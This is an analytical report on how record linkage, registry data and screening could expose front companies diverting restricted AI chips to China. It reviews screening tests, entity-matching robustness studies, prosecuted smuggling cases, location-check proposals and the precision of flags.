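One small change per name raised the miss rate in Guernsey's customer screening from 4 to 16 per cent. Finland's regulator, FIN-FSA, found a similar weakness in 2025. It tested 17 firms and rated only seven as good at finding altered names among customers, and only five at finding them in payments (*Thematic review concerning sanctions screening*, 2026). HKMA reported that results were also less consistent for altered names in Hong Kong's 2017 test, which McGlynn says applied "minor" changes.

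The South African figures suggest that firms can recover much of the loss. The average score on altered names rose by 19 points in three years, while the share of firms that screened by hand fell from 20 to 3 per cent. Nobody separated the effect of better software from that of better settings, and the review had no comparison group. Settings probably matter a good deal, since the standard program in Huyut's test found nearly every name with typing errors when its threshold was suitable. In Finland, firms that had outsourced the maintenance of their systems did worse on both exact and altered names, but this may be due as much to the kind of firm that outsources as to the outsourcing itself.

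The Central Bank of the UAE warned that if a firm aims only to catch every name, it may get so many false alerts that it overlooks the true ones and builds up a backlog.

The names in these tests are still much easier to catch than those a determined buyer would choose. The hardest may have been one by the UAE's capital markets regulator, which tested 46 systems on alternative name forms and on Arabic names written in Latin letters, with variable results, AML Analytics reports. Even there, each test name was a form of the listed name, so a bank could score 100 per cent on all these tests and still miss "Aumist".

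### Experiments on altered records

In *Probing the Robustness of Pre-trained Language Models for Entity Matching*, Akbarian Rastaghi, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2022) also altered the records compared by two models trained to match songs in two online shops. They shuffled the columns, removed some, blanked out values, added irrelevant ones and wrote numbers in different formats. On average, these changes lowered F1 by 0.4 to 2.05 points, depending on the model and how it was trained. The largest drop in a single test was about 4.5 points.

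They removed or blanked out only fields that did not decide the match, such as the price. Someone trying to avoid a match would change the deciding fields, so the small losses are weak evidence of how well matching would withstand evasion. The test set also had only 27 true pairs.

Their work on training is more useful. Adding altered copies of the training records is a standard way to make a model sturdier, but it helped in only 3 of 56 cases when they tested their own model on other kinds of data. An investigator therefore can't assume that a vendor's model will handle new forms of evasion because its training data included some misspelled names. Giving more weight to the rare true matches during training was part of a design that held up better than the leading model of the time.

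How a model reads letters also affects how it handles typing errors. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a system for detecting phishing emails, which often imitate well-known brands. It tests whether a model can still match a brand name to the original after letters are replaced, deleted, swapped or repeated. CharacterBERT, which builds up words from their letters, did far better than BERT, an older model that splits words into larger pieces. For BERT, one changed letter can turn a familiar piece into several unfamiliar ones.

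Comparing spellings doesn't help when a company's whole name is new, but comparing other fields can. *LEMON* (2021), a method for explaining why a matcher accepted or rejected a pair, showed that reversing the decision can take large changes when the records have many good fields. A seller can therefore ask a buyer for its registration number, directors, telephone number and delivery address before shipping, so that the buyer has more details to falsify consistently. Analysts who buy trade records have only the information the shipper entered.

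### New names for the same company

An analyst who has a mainland company's social credit code can track the company even if it changes its registered name or address. The Entity List generally lacks these codes, so it is best to look one up soon after BIS lists the company, while the old name still leads to the right entry. The main difficulty is getting access to the mainland register.

Many listed companies are fronts, according to Matthew Borman, a senior BIS official who oversaw export controls until March 2025. He told Reuters, in an article carried by The Sun Malaysia, that they can "move to a different address with a different name". This could describe a company that changes its registered details or one whose managers abandon it and register another. An analyst can trace the first back to its old entry through its registration number, but in the second case the new company has a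 new number.

### Names like a reputable firm's

A buyer can also pick a name that resembles a well-known company's. In an invented example, a new firm registers as "Bukit Lampu System Trading", a name close to that of Bukit Lampu Systems, a respected data-centre operator with ten years of accounts. A careless match would attribute the older firm's history to the new one. Lowering the similarity threshold, the usual way to catch altered spellings, makes this mistake more likely.

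Ordinary spelling scores offer little protection. Allen and Hatfield found that conventional methods gave genuine variants and near misses similar average scores, so no threshold separated them well. The language models they tested usually scored near misses below 10 out of 100 and variants above 90. But the models' advantage over conventional methods on near misses was smaller for names than for addresses, and the test included no Chinese companies.

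A registration number settles the question if the seller looks it up instead of copying it from the order. The seller should also confirm the order with the older company, using contact details it finds independently. This takes one telephone call per customer, which is little effort for a server order worth millions of dollars.

### Successor companies and Nettrix

BIS put Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers and servers, on the Entity List in June 2019. Former Sugon executives founded Nettrix the same year, and it became one of China's largest makers of AI servers. According to *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a New York Times investigation, Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft did business with Nettrix without breaking any American law. The restrictions on Sugon did not cover Nettrix, a separate company.

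Sugon and Nettrix can be connected by comparing their managers but not their names. Asia Times wrote that it was not difficult to trace the links between top executives at Sugon, Nettrix and a third company, Suma. Sugon went public in Shanghai in 2014, and listed companies publish the names and careers of their senior managers, which small trading companies rarely do.

Without such biographies, one shared name is weak evidence. If a listed firm has ten managers, every other company has five, and one person in 10,000 has any given name, each other company has about a 0.5 per cent chance of sharing a name with the listed firm by coincidence. Among a million companies, that produces about 5,000 accidental matches. Only about ten companies would share two names by coincidence, so two shared names are much stronger evidence than one. Real names are not equally common, however, and a match on a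 common name such as Wang Lei adds little evidence.

Nettrix also shows why shared managers do not prove evasion. People who have built servers for years tend to start server companies, and a listing gives them a reason to leave because it cuts their employer off from its suppliers. We would expect both honest engineers and people trying to get round the restrictions to found a new company shortly after the listing.

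Newspapers accused Nettrix of supplying servers with Intel and Nvidia chips to sanctioned Chinese organisations, including universities with defence laboratories, according to Semiconductor Packaging News' *Sugon spin-off helps China evade US chip bans*. Nettrix denies violating sanctions. It did business under its own name, so its executives' careers alone don't make it a front for Sugon. Evidence that Sugon paid for Nettrix's purchases, received its goods or gave its managers instructions would be far stronger.

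### The lag before a listing

BIS added Nettrix to the Entity List in March 2025, more than five years after the company was founded. An agency has nothing to notice until a company starts buying. Someone then has to spot the purchases, link them to a military user or a listed firm, and assemble evidence that a committee of several government departments will accept. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told the New York Times that the work was "enormously difficult". Asia Times gives the bureau's annual budget as $191 million.

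As a hypothetical example, suppose BIS lists each company 24 months after its first order. A network that switched to a new buying company every 12 months would never order through a listed one. If it switched every 36 months, its current buyer would be on the list a third of the time.

Exporters and banks can do little to shorten this lag by updating their lists faster. About two-thirds of the British firms the FCA examined applied updates within a day, so instant updates would save them at most a day out of 24 months. The FCA also describes firms that keep their own lists of companies they suspect, which need no committee's approval. These lists can shorten the lag, but the companies on them may never learn they are listed or get a chance to object.

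WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, says that Chinese firms rename and "re-shell faster than any list updates". It has an interest in saying so, and its sales page gives no error rates, but the Nettrix dates are consistent with the claim. WireScreen and its competitors let users search by person, telephone number or email address, which can find a successor company before it is listed but also finds former colleagues who have gone into the same business.

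### Owners on paper

Holding shares as a nominee for someone else is legal in many places and often innocent, for instance when an investor wants privacy. A register that names the nominee is usually correct about who holds the shares, so better matching will only confirm the nominee's identity.

WireScreen advertises that it traces ownership through more than six layers and finds nominee arrangements. Tracing more layers helps when each company in the chain declares its real shareholder. If an accountant in Penang holds Bukit Lampu's shares for Qiulan, the recorded chain stops at the accountant, so tracing more layers won't reveal Qiulan.

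Some buyers don't need a nominee, because an intermediary with no links to them buys the goods. Fortune (2026) reports that court records in one American case describe a message in which a defendant allegedly sought customers to act as a fake front company. In another case, the Justice Department alleges that the defendants used a pass-through company to hide their real customers. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials. The universities did not have to disguise their names, since C4ADS could identify them.

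Payments can still expose such an arrangement. The FCA describes a bank whose monitoring flagged a repeat payment between the same parties. The payment turned out to be for controlled goods on their way to Russia. When the bank searched its records, it found an earlier, similar payment that had passed name screening because a logistics company in a third country hid the destination.

### Traces that evasion leaves

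Evasion can leave its own traces. A company set up to replace a listed one has a recent founding date, little history and often a sudden large order. A dormant company bought for the purpose may switch from textiles to servers within a month. According to the FCA, some British firms compared customers' transactions before and after major sanctions events to look for trade that had moved to new routes.

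Many honest companies share these traces. Hong Kong registers well over 100,000 new companies a year and has about 1.5 million in all, so something like one in ten is less than a year old. Newness is even less informative in AI computing, because the boom that began in late 2022 produced many new data-centre firms. Companies in the industry also commonly change their name and business. Applied Digital, an American data-centre company, hosted bitcoin miners under the name Applied Blockchain until late 2022, then moved into AI computing. A simple rule based on a new name, a new line of business and GPU purchases after October 2022 would flag it.

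Requiring several traces at once helps less than it seems to. If one honest company in ten is new and one in ten uses a secretarial firm's address, only one in 100 would have both traces if the two were unrelated. But new companies often rent such addresses. If half of new companies do, five in 100 honest companies have both.

Adding more traces also increases the chance that an honest company shows at least one. WireScreen advertises over 100 automated risk flags per company. If each of 100 flags wrongly marked 1 per cent of honest companies, independently of the others, 63 per cent of honest companies would have at least one flag. If the flags tended to occur together, fewer honest companies would be flagged, but still far too many to investigate.

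The most useful trace is a pair of records with unrelated names that share a detail they are unlikely to share by accident. One example is "Aumist" with Qiulan's direct telephone number. Another is the Shengda email address behind the website of Fortune Global, the Hong Kong buyer in the Texas case. A program can search for such pairs by ignoring names and requiring a match on a rare detail. It will also return sister companies, companies that changed their names for legitimate reasons, and clients of the same web designer, but the list will be short enough for a person to check, and each result comes with a document showing the shared detail.

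## What the known smuggling cases would have shown

Prosecutors and journalists have described enough diversion cases to examine whether record linkage could have exposed them sooner. A fair test uses only records that existed when the buyer placed its order and accounts for who could have seen them. It also disregards the outcome, because almost any company's file seems to contain something odd after an arrest. The evidence varies in strength, since an indictment or criminal complaint contains only allegations, while a guilty plea is an admission.

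### American companies buying for customers in China

In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Janford Realtor, LLC, of Tampa, Florida. Two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled the company, which never took part in a property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The indictment alleges that the group got 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips.

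The Justice Department names no listed company behind Janford, so a search of the Entity List would probably have found nothing. A trace of the owners would have led to Ho, an American citizen, and Li, a Chinese citizen living in California, and many honest companies have similar owners. The plainest warning was the word "Realtor" on an order for AI chips, which gave a seller reason to ask questions. But the alleged supplier was another defendant, Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, and the firms that sold to him saw an ordinary purchase by an electronics dealer. The group also bought through another American company, according to Fortune (2025), so some orders didn't carry the odd name. Corvex, which had been about to hire Raymond, told Fortune that it had no part in the alleged conduct and had withdrawn its offer.

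The indictment also lists nine wire transfers from two Chinese companies to Janford and Raymond's firm, according to aggregoctt's *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*, a copy of an Ars Technica article. Chinese investors buy property in Florida, so a bank could easily mistake a transfer to a company with "realtor" in its name for part of a property sale. The name would look wrong to a chip seller, but only someone who saw both the order and the payment could have noticed the contradiction.

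Hao Global, the Texas company that bought Nvidia chips as a domestic customer, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, as did its owner, Alan Hao Hsu. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called the company a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). A credit check might have revealed more than an ownership search, because the company had almost no assets but was ordering boards worth $10.8 million.

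The false American end user was the weakest part of Hsu's story. A seller can look up a declared end user in a state register, find its phone number independently and ask whether it is expecting any GPUs. This check works only if the seller asks who the end user is and doubts the answer, and sellers have less reason to do either when the sale is domestic.

Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Yuan ran a Virginia company, the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT group, and a good database would probably contain that ownership link. But the Justice Department alleges that he recruited people to inspect relabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company. It does not describe his firm as a buyer, so a check on the buyers would not have led to it. The department does not say what started the investigation, but it says federal authorities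 had detained some of the equipment and alleges that Yuan discussed what story his company could tell to get it back.

Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles, was harder to tell from an honest business. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with documents that named permitted end users. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade's website offers Supermicro-based servers and several Nvidia products. A supplier that compared the order with the company's name, owner and line of business would have found no mismatch.

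According to the indictment, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally earn money by moving servers and have little reason to pay for them. Freight agents sometimes pay on a customer's behalf, so the payments would have justified only a question. An analyst who knew the payers' names could have looked up their line of business in the Malaysian register, but Earthmade's suppliers never saw who was paying Earthmade. Earthmade's bank could see the payers but would not normally have known which end users the export papers named.

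In one alleged deal, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, and shipped them through Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. One of his alleged partners later admitted to an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Kovar, writing in CRN, does not say whether this admission started the American case. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government, which goes further than the deal Kovar describes. CRN asked Lui and Earthmade for comment but reached a recorded message.

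Prosecutors described a different method in another case, against Zheng, Kelly and English. They allege that English, "purporting to act on behalf of a Thailand-based company", ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, and that 600 of them contained a controlled chip (U.S. Department of Justice). Matching the company's name to the Thai register would have confirmed only that the company existed, not that English represented it. A call to its registered office might have settled that question, unless people there were involved in the plan.

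### A pass-through buyer with help inside the manufacturer

The Supermicro case involves the most money and is the hardest for record linkage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Its executives allegedly helped prepare false records stating that the company would use the servers itself. Servers went from the United States to Taiwan, then to Company-1, and then to China in unmarked boxes.

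According to the indictment, the orders were directed by Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office. The third defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was an outside broker. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and he resigned his positions the day after his arrest in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro has pointed out that it is not a defendant, as CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reports.

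Outsiders can't look up Company-1 in a register because prosecutors have not published its name. According to the allegations, it bought the machines in its own name, so a search would not have had to match variant spellings. The announcement mentions no Chinese owner. The alleged lie was about what the company would do with the machines, which no register records.

An analyst could have checked whether Company-1 had anywhere to put the servers. At the $281,000 a server that Earthmade allegedly paid, $2.5 billion buys about 8,900 machines. A server with eight H100 chips draws around 10 kilowatts at full load, so running them all would take about 90 megawatts before cooling. A data centre of that size needs planning permission and a grid connection, and it is visible in satellite images. This check can work even when the company's name and shareholders raise no suspicion. It would be less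 useful against a buyer that has large data centres and diverts part of each order.

The defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who compared the stickers with the invoices could have found every serial number, even though the numbers were on the wrong machines.

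The manufacturer's compliance staff also could not assume that colleagues were giving them honest information. PBS reports that Taiwan has separately charged nine people, including Nvidia and Super Micro staff, over illegal AI server exports to China. A matching program normally treats a seller's own customer file as the reliable side of the comparison, which is unsafe if an insider wrote part of the file.

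### What the dollar figures count

News accounts, including Dennis and Faisal (2026, *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*), add the four main American cases together to get about $974 million in diverted chips and servers, but the four figures measure different things.

| Case | Reported sum | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | $3.89 million | Wire transfers from China to the defendants | The value of the chips |
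| Hao Global | $160 million | Exports and attempted exports | The share that arrived, about $50 million |
| Supermicro servers | $510 million | Servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 | Diversion at any other time |
| Earthmade | $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled over the whole scheme | Nothing obvious; the $176 million in payments covers ten months |

Dennis says Ho and Li collected the $3.89 million at Janford. The Justice Department says only that "the conspirators" received it, and some of the transfers went to Raymond's company.

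In the Hao Global case, Covering Katy, a local news site, reports from court documents that Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips and paid $53 million. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. CyberScoop interprets the plea agreement to mean that the company sold $160 million worth to Chinese businesses. The $50 million estimate fits the other evidence better, since Hsu received a little over $50 million from China. If that estimate is right, less than a third of the $160 million worth of chips reached China.

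The $510 million covers only a few weeks, and the Justice Department gives no total for the two years, so the figure doesn't show that about 20 per cent of the $2.5 billion was diverted. If all the allegations are true, the amount diverted through Company-1 is between $510 million and $2.5 billion. Using the $50 million for Hao Global and leaving the other two cases unchanged, the combined total is between about $864 million and $2.9 billion.

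### Licences for companies with empty offices

In the prosecutions, the ownership records were accurate as far as anyone has reported, but they did not reveal the customers in China. By contrast, the New York Times found that the Commerce Department had approved two Chinese companies to buy H200 chips even though their connections to companies under US restrictions were on record.

One of them, New Matrix, was about 17 months old. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish edition of the Times story, reports that the company's registered address was an unfinished shell in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing and that the building's directory did not list the company. Offices listed for the other company, Maginfra, were also empty, and receptionists at the buildings did not know either firm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies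 cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian summary, reports that New Matrix's founder, Li Bin, has ties to Wise Road, an investment firm under US sanctions, and to the state-backed Tsinghua Unigroup. It also reports that Maginfra shares patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker that the US blacklisted in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military.

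The name "Li Bin" is too common to prove a link without a biography or an identity number. A joint patent is much better evidence, because the filing lists both applicants in Chinese characters and gives a date. It shows that the two companies worked together, but not that one owns or buys for the other.

A licensing officer could have found the founding date, the shared patents and, with some effort, the founder's career from Washington, but only a visit could have shown that the office was empty. An empty registered address can have an innocent explanation, such as a company that has not moved in yet. The public reports do not show whether the Commerce Department knew of the links and accepted them. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times she doubted that the department or Nvidia was checking that buyers kept to their licences.

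Neither company is accused in these reports of diverting chips. New Matrix had permission to build H200s into computers, so the machines would have gone to other users, whom a check on New Matrix would not cover. About two dozen companies have licences, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that deliveries had barely begun by July 2026. In the quarter that ended that month, H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026).

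### Megaspeed and the serial numbers

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, on its trade blacklist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says Alice Huang, who used to control it, left in August 2025, according to *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Korea Times.

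An analyst could have traced Megaspeed's corporate history. According to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026), which summarises the same investigation, Megaspeed was once the overseas subsidiary of 7Road, a gaming company, and took its present name in 2023. Century Huatong, a Chinese gaming group that developed a large data centre in Shanghai, holds an interest in 7Road. A search for "Megaspeed" in records from before 2023 would have missed these links, but the company's registration number would have led to its former name, and that name to the gaming business. This history would have been a good reason to ask who currently owned Megaspeed, which matters because sales of advanced chips depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

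The strongest new evidence comes from filings that identify machines. China's central bank runs a registry in which lenders record equipment that secures a loan or lease. In it, Reuters found filings by companies linked to Alice Huang's family and associates that covered up to 764 servers and modules, worth $270 million. Much of the equipment was at the Shanghai data centre. The figure of 764 is an upper limit because the same machine can secure one loan after another and may be counted more than once.

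An investigator can identify a chip even when the registry doesn't name it. The New York Times reviewed hundreds of pages of filings that listed serial numbers for "AI high-performance servers" but did not mention Nvidia. Its reporters looked up the numbers on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte, which showed what the servers contained. They traced nearly 400 servers this way, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), which republished the story. Most held H100 or H200 chips, and 28 held Blackwell chips.

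Bloomberg used one serial number to identify a 72-GPU Blackwell rack at the same Shanghai data centre. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the firm Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Another company there, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a Blackwell server in the documents for a 90 million yuan loan.

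Serial numbers are useful for matching because, like company registration numbers, they have no alternative spellings. They also stay the same through every resale, and lenders want them recorded correctly because a bank that can't identify its collateral can't seize it. A buyer that borrows against its machines therefore has to describe them accurately to its bank, even if it wants to hide them from American customs.

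The filings do not show how the machines got to China. Reuters points out that they also do not show when the equipment entered the country or prove that it contained banned chips. One deal covers 128 servers with eight processors each, or 1,024 chips, and gives their combined computing power as "989 PFLOPs". That is about 0.97 petaflops per chip, close to the 0.99 of an H100 at a common level of precision. But the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, reaches the same speed, so the figure is equally consistent with smuggled chips and lawfully sold ones.

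Dates cause the same trouble elsewhere. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026), Bloomberg found that Aperia, Nvidia's partner in Singapore, had bought Dell servers with H800 chips that later turned up in Chinese filings. Bloomberg did not say how the servers reached China. Whether the shipments broke American law depends partly on their dates. H200 sales to China, for example, were banned before December 2025, but a chip that arrived later may have had a licence. The Times notes that many of its filings date from before the change.

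Linking the servers to Alice Huang also relies on family ties, which company registers don't record. Corporate records connect the firms to Huang Yu, whom Reuters identifies as her sister, and to Kang Wei, who the Times says "appears to be" her husband. Kang chaired Wuhu Century Longteng, one of the companies that received the servers, until 2024. A register can show that someone named Kang Wei held the post, but showing whom he married takes other evidence. The name "Huang Yu" is also common enough to need the same care as "Wang Lei". None of the filings shows that Megaspeed supplied these servers.

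Nvidia did not answer the Times' request for comment. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in a statement on 1 December that the company had followed US export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. Super Micro said it did not do business with the companies in question. Gigabyte asked to see the records and said it was looking into the matter. According to Faisal, it has also said that servers found in Shanghai had gone to a customer in Malaysia and that it did not know how they got to China. Tencent, which owns about 10 per cent of Century Huatong, told Reuters that it had never owned or run the data centre and had no dealings with Megaspeed. It also said that others had used its name there without permission, so an analyst could have wrongly linked the site to Tencent by relying on the name.

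Chinese tenders also identify buyers at the end of the smuggling route. The restricted universities that C4ADS and Yang found buying Nvidia chips appear in tenders under their own names, but the seller abroad would have checked a different buyer and found nothing. Tenders are most useful for tracing chips backwards, from a university to its dealer and, if the dealer's imports are on record, to the dealer's supplier.

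### The cases side by side

The third column lists only what existed when the buyer placed its order, or, for New Matrix and Maginfra, when the department approved them.

| Case | Front and declared story | Recorded clue | What exposed it, as far as is public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Florida "realtor"; false destinations | Name did not fit the goods; payments from China | Intercepted exports; origin of the inquiry unpublished | Charges against four people |
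| Hao Global | Texas shell; false American end user | Few assets; payments from China | Seizures and payment records; origin unpublished | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| Supermicro servers | Company-1, "end user" of $2.5 billion in servers | Perhaps no data centre large enough | Messages and camera footage appear in the evidence; origin unpublished | Charges against three people; Liaw pleaded not guilty |
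| Earthmade | Real server dealer; false end users | Shipping companies paid for the servers | Payments, and a statement to a Malaysian official; origin unpublished | Charges against the owner |
| New Matrix and Maginfra | Licensed buyers of H200 chips | Founder's career; shared patents and staff | Reporters' visits and records | No charges reported |
| Megaspeed | Singapore cloud company | Former name and Chinese corporate roots | Press and official investigations | Blacklisted; denies wrongdoing |
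| Listed universities | None; bought openly in China | Chinese name in the tender | Tender searches | Already under US restrictions |

Record linkage works when someone has recorded the hidden relationship. The patents, the renaming of Megaspeed and the tenders were all on record, and better matching across scripts and former names would have found them faster. Record linkage fails when a company with a clean record and real owners lies about the end user. Ho and Li really owned Janford, Hsu owned Hao Global and Lui owned Earthmade, so even a program that made no linkage errors would have cleared all three companies.

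The clues in those three cases were instead pairs of facts that did not fit together, such as a realtor buying GPUs or a freight company paying for servers. Software can search for such mismatches, but it first has to identify the companies correctly, and different organizations usually hold the facts. A supplier knows the order, a bank knows the payer and customs knows the destination. Normally only an investigator with legal powers can combine this information, and prosecutors seem to have built their cases that way.

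### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The table does not show how often linkage would work, because it includes only cases that came to light, and some kinds of front come to light more easily than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 fronts leave a recorded link to their real customer and 60 leave none. If investigators catch half of the 40 and one in ten of the 60, they will know of 26 fronts, and 20 of those, or 77 per cent, will have a recorded link. Anyone who tested a matching tool on those 26 would think it could expose about three-quarters of all fronts, but it could expose at most 40 per cent.

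The bias can also go the other way, depending on who found the case. Reporters work mainly from public records and interviews, so the cases they find tend to have left a public trace. Federal agents can obtain bank records and messages, so their cases include fronts that no public record would have exposed. The mix of cases in the table therefore reflects who investigated them more than how smugglers operate.

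The four main prosecutions also involve American companies or people, because those are the easiest for American prosecutors to reach. A Malaysian firm that bought Taiwanese-built servers and paid from Hong Kong could stay out of their files. The loan registry is also incomplete. It lists only equipment that a borrower pledged or leased, so a buyer that paid cash for its servers would not be in it.

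### Notifying transfers and checking location

Grunewald and Fist propose that companies notify BIS when controlled chips change hands and that chips support location checks. These measures would help detect diversion that company records can't show.

Notification would let BIS link sales by different sellers, each of whom now knows only its own customer. It would be most useful if every notice included the chips' serial numbers. BIS could then trace a server from Los Angeles to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur, and would know whom to question when the same number appeared in a Shanghai loan filing. Gigabyte's reply shows the current limit, since the company could name a Malaysian customer but no later buyer.

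A rule that required notices only for exports would have missed Hao Global's purchase inside the United States and Janford's purchases from an Alabama dealer. Notices would also have the same problems with names unless they included the recipient's registration number. And a smuggler can lie on a notice as easily as on an end-user form. Company-1, for example, could have reported that it still had all its servers. But the false report would be on file, and a single contradictory serial number would expose it.

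A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. In one version, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, because it holds a secret key, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that reply could come from Kuala Lumpur but not from Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away and would need at least 38 milliseconds. Relaying the challenge through another computer only adds delay. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion also causes delays.

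Such a check would have exposed the replicas in the warehouse, because a dummy server can't respond. It would also have flagged Earthmade's 27 servers once somebody plugged them in. It can't locate chips that are switched off or disconnected from the internet, so an owner could avoid it by keeping them offline. BIS or the manufacturer would have to treat it as a reason to inspect when chips stop responding for a long time, which would mean visiting some honest buyers with closed networks.

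On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would start requiring overseas buyers to use software that tracks the location of its chips, according to The Straits Times. It also plans to hire a chief compliance officer. Software on the buyer's machines is easier to tamper with than a secret key inside the chip, and a requirement for future buyers does not cover the servers already in China.

The rules now cover more than location. An H200 in Beijing may be there under licence, and a location check would not show whether New Matrix or a military laboratory was using it. A server in Johor that has never moved may be doing all its work for a customer in Hangzhou, which can require a licence under the November rule. An investigator has to use company names and ownership records to find that customer.

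## How many flagged companies are really fronts

A search for hidden buyers starts from a long list of companies, nearly all of them honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 companies outside China buy AI servers and that 100 of them are fronts. A screening program compares each buyer's name, owners and address with registers and restricted-party lists. Suppose it flags 60 per cent of the fronts and 2 per cent of the honest buyers.

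The program therefore flags 60 fronts and 398 of the 19,900 honest buyers, so only 60 of the 458 flags, about 13 per cent, are right. Precision in matching pairs of records also falls when true matches are rare, but a flag on a buyer can be wrong even if every match behind it is correct. For example, the program may correctly find that Bukit Lampu shares a director with a listed firm, but Bukit Lampu may still be buying servers for its own use.

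At a lower false-flag rate of 0.2 per cent, the program still finds 60 fronts but flags only about 40 honest buyers, so about 60 per cent of its flags are right.

A detection rate of 60 per cent may be far too high for a screen that relies on names. When a parent and its subsidiary shared no distinctive word in their names, the methods Gupta tested found at most about 5 per cent of the links. Suppose 100 of 20,000 buyers are fronts, and a screen finds 4 per cent of the fronts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other buyers. It would flag four fronts and 398 honest companies, so about 1 per cent of its flags would be right. Picking 402 buyers at random would find two fronts on average.

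The share of correct flags also depends on how many fronts there are to find.

| Screen | 20 fronts among 20,000 buyers | 100 fronts | 500 fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 60%, wrongly flags 2% | 3% | 13% | 43% |
| Finds 60%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 23% | 60% | 88% |
| Finds 4%, wrongly flags 2% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Finds 4%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 2% | 9% | 34% |

Nobody knows how many fronts there are or what share of them any screen finds. The false-flag rate is easier to estimate. If a program flags 458 of 20,000 buyers, it cannot have wrongly flagged more than about 2.3 per cent of the honest ones, and an analyst can check a sample of the flags to narrow the figure further. But if investigators check all 458 and confirm 60 fronts, that result is equally consistent with a total of 100 fronts, of which the screen found 60 per cent, and a total of 1,500, of which it found 4 per cent.

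The total of 20,000 buyers is uncertain too. An exporter has a list of its own customers, but many of them are resellers, and nobody has a full list of the companies that buy from resellers.

### When to ship, review or refuse

A seller with a suspicious order can ship it, refuse it, or pay for a review. The best choice depends on the probability p that the buyer is a front and on three costs: M for missing a front, W for refusing an honest customer, and R for a review. Shipping costs p × M on average and refusing costs (1 − p) × W. A review costs R, assuming it always settles the question. Reviewing is cheapest when p is between R/M and 1 − R/W. Shipping is cheapest below that range, and refusing is cheapest above it. These limits serve the same purpose as Fellegi and Sunter's two thresholds, but they are based on costs instead of error rates.

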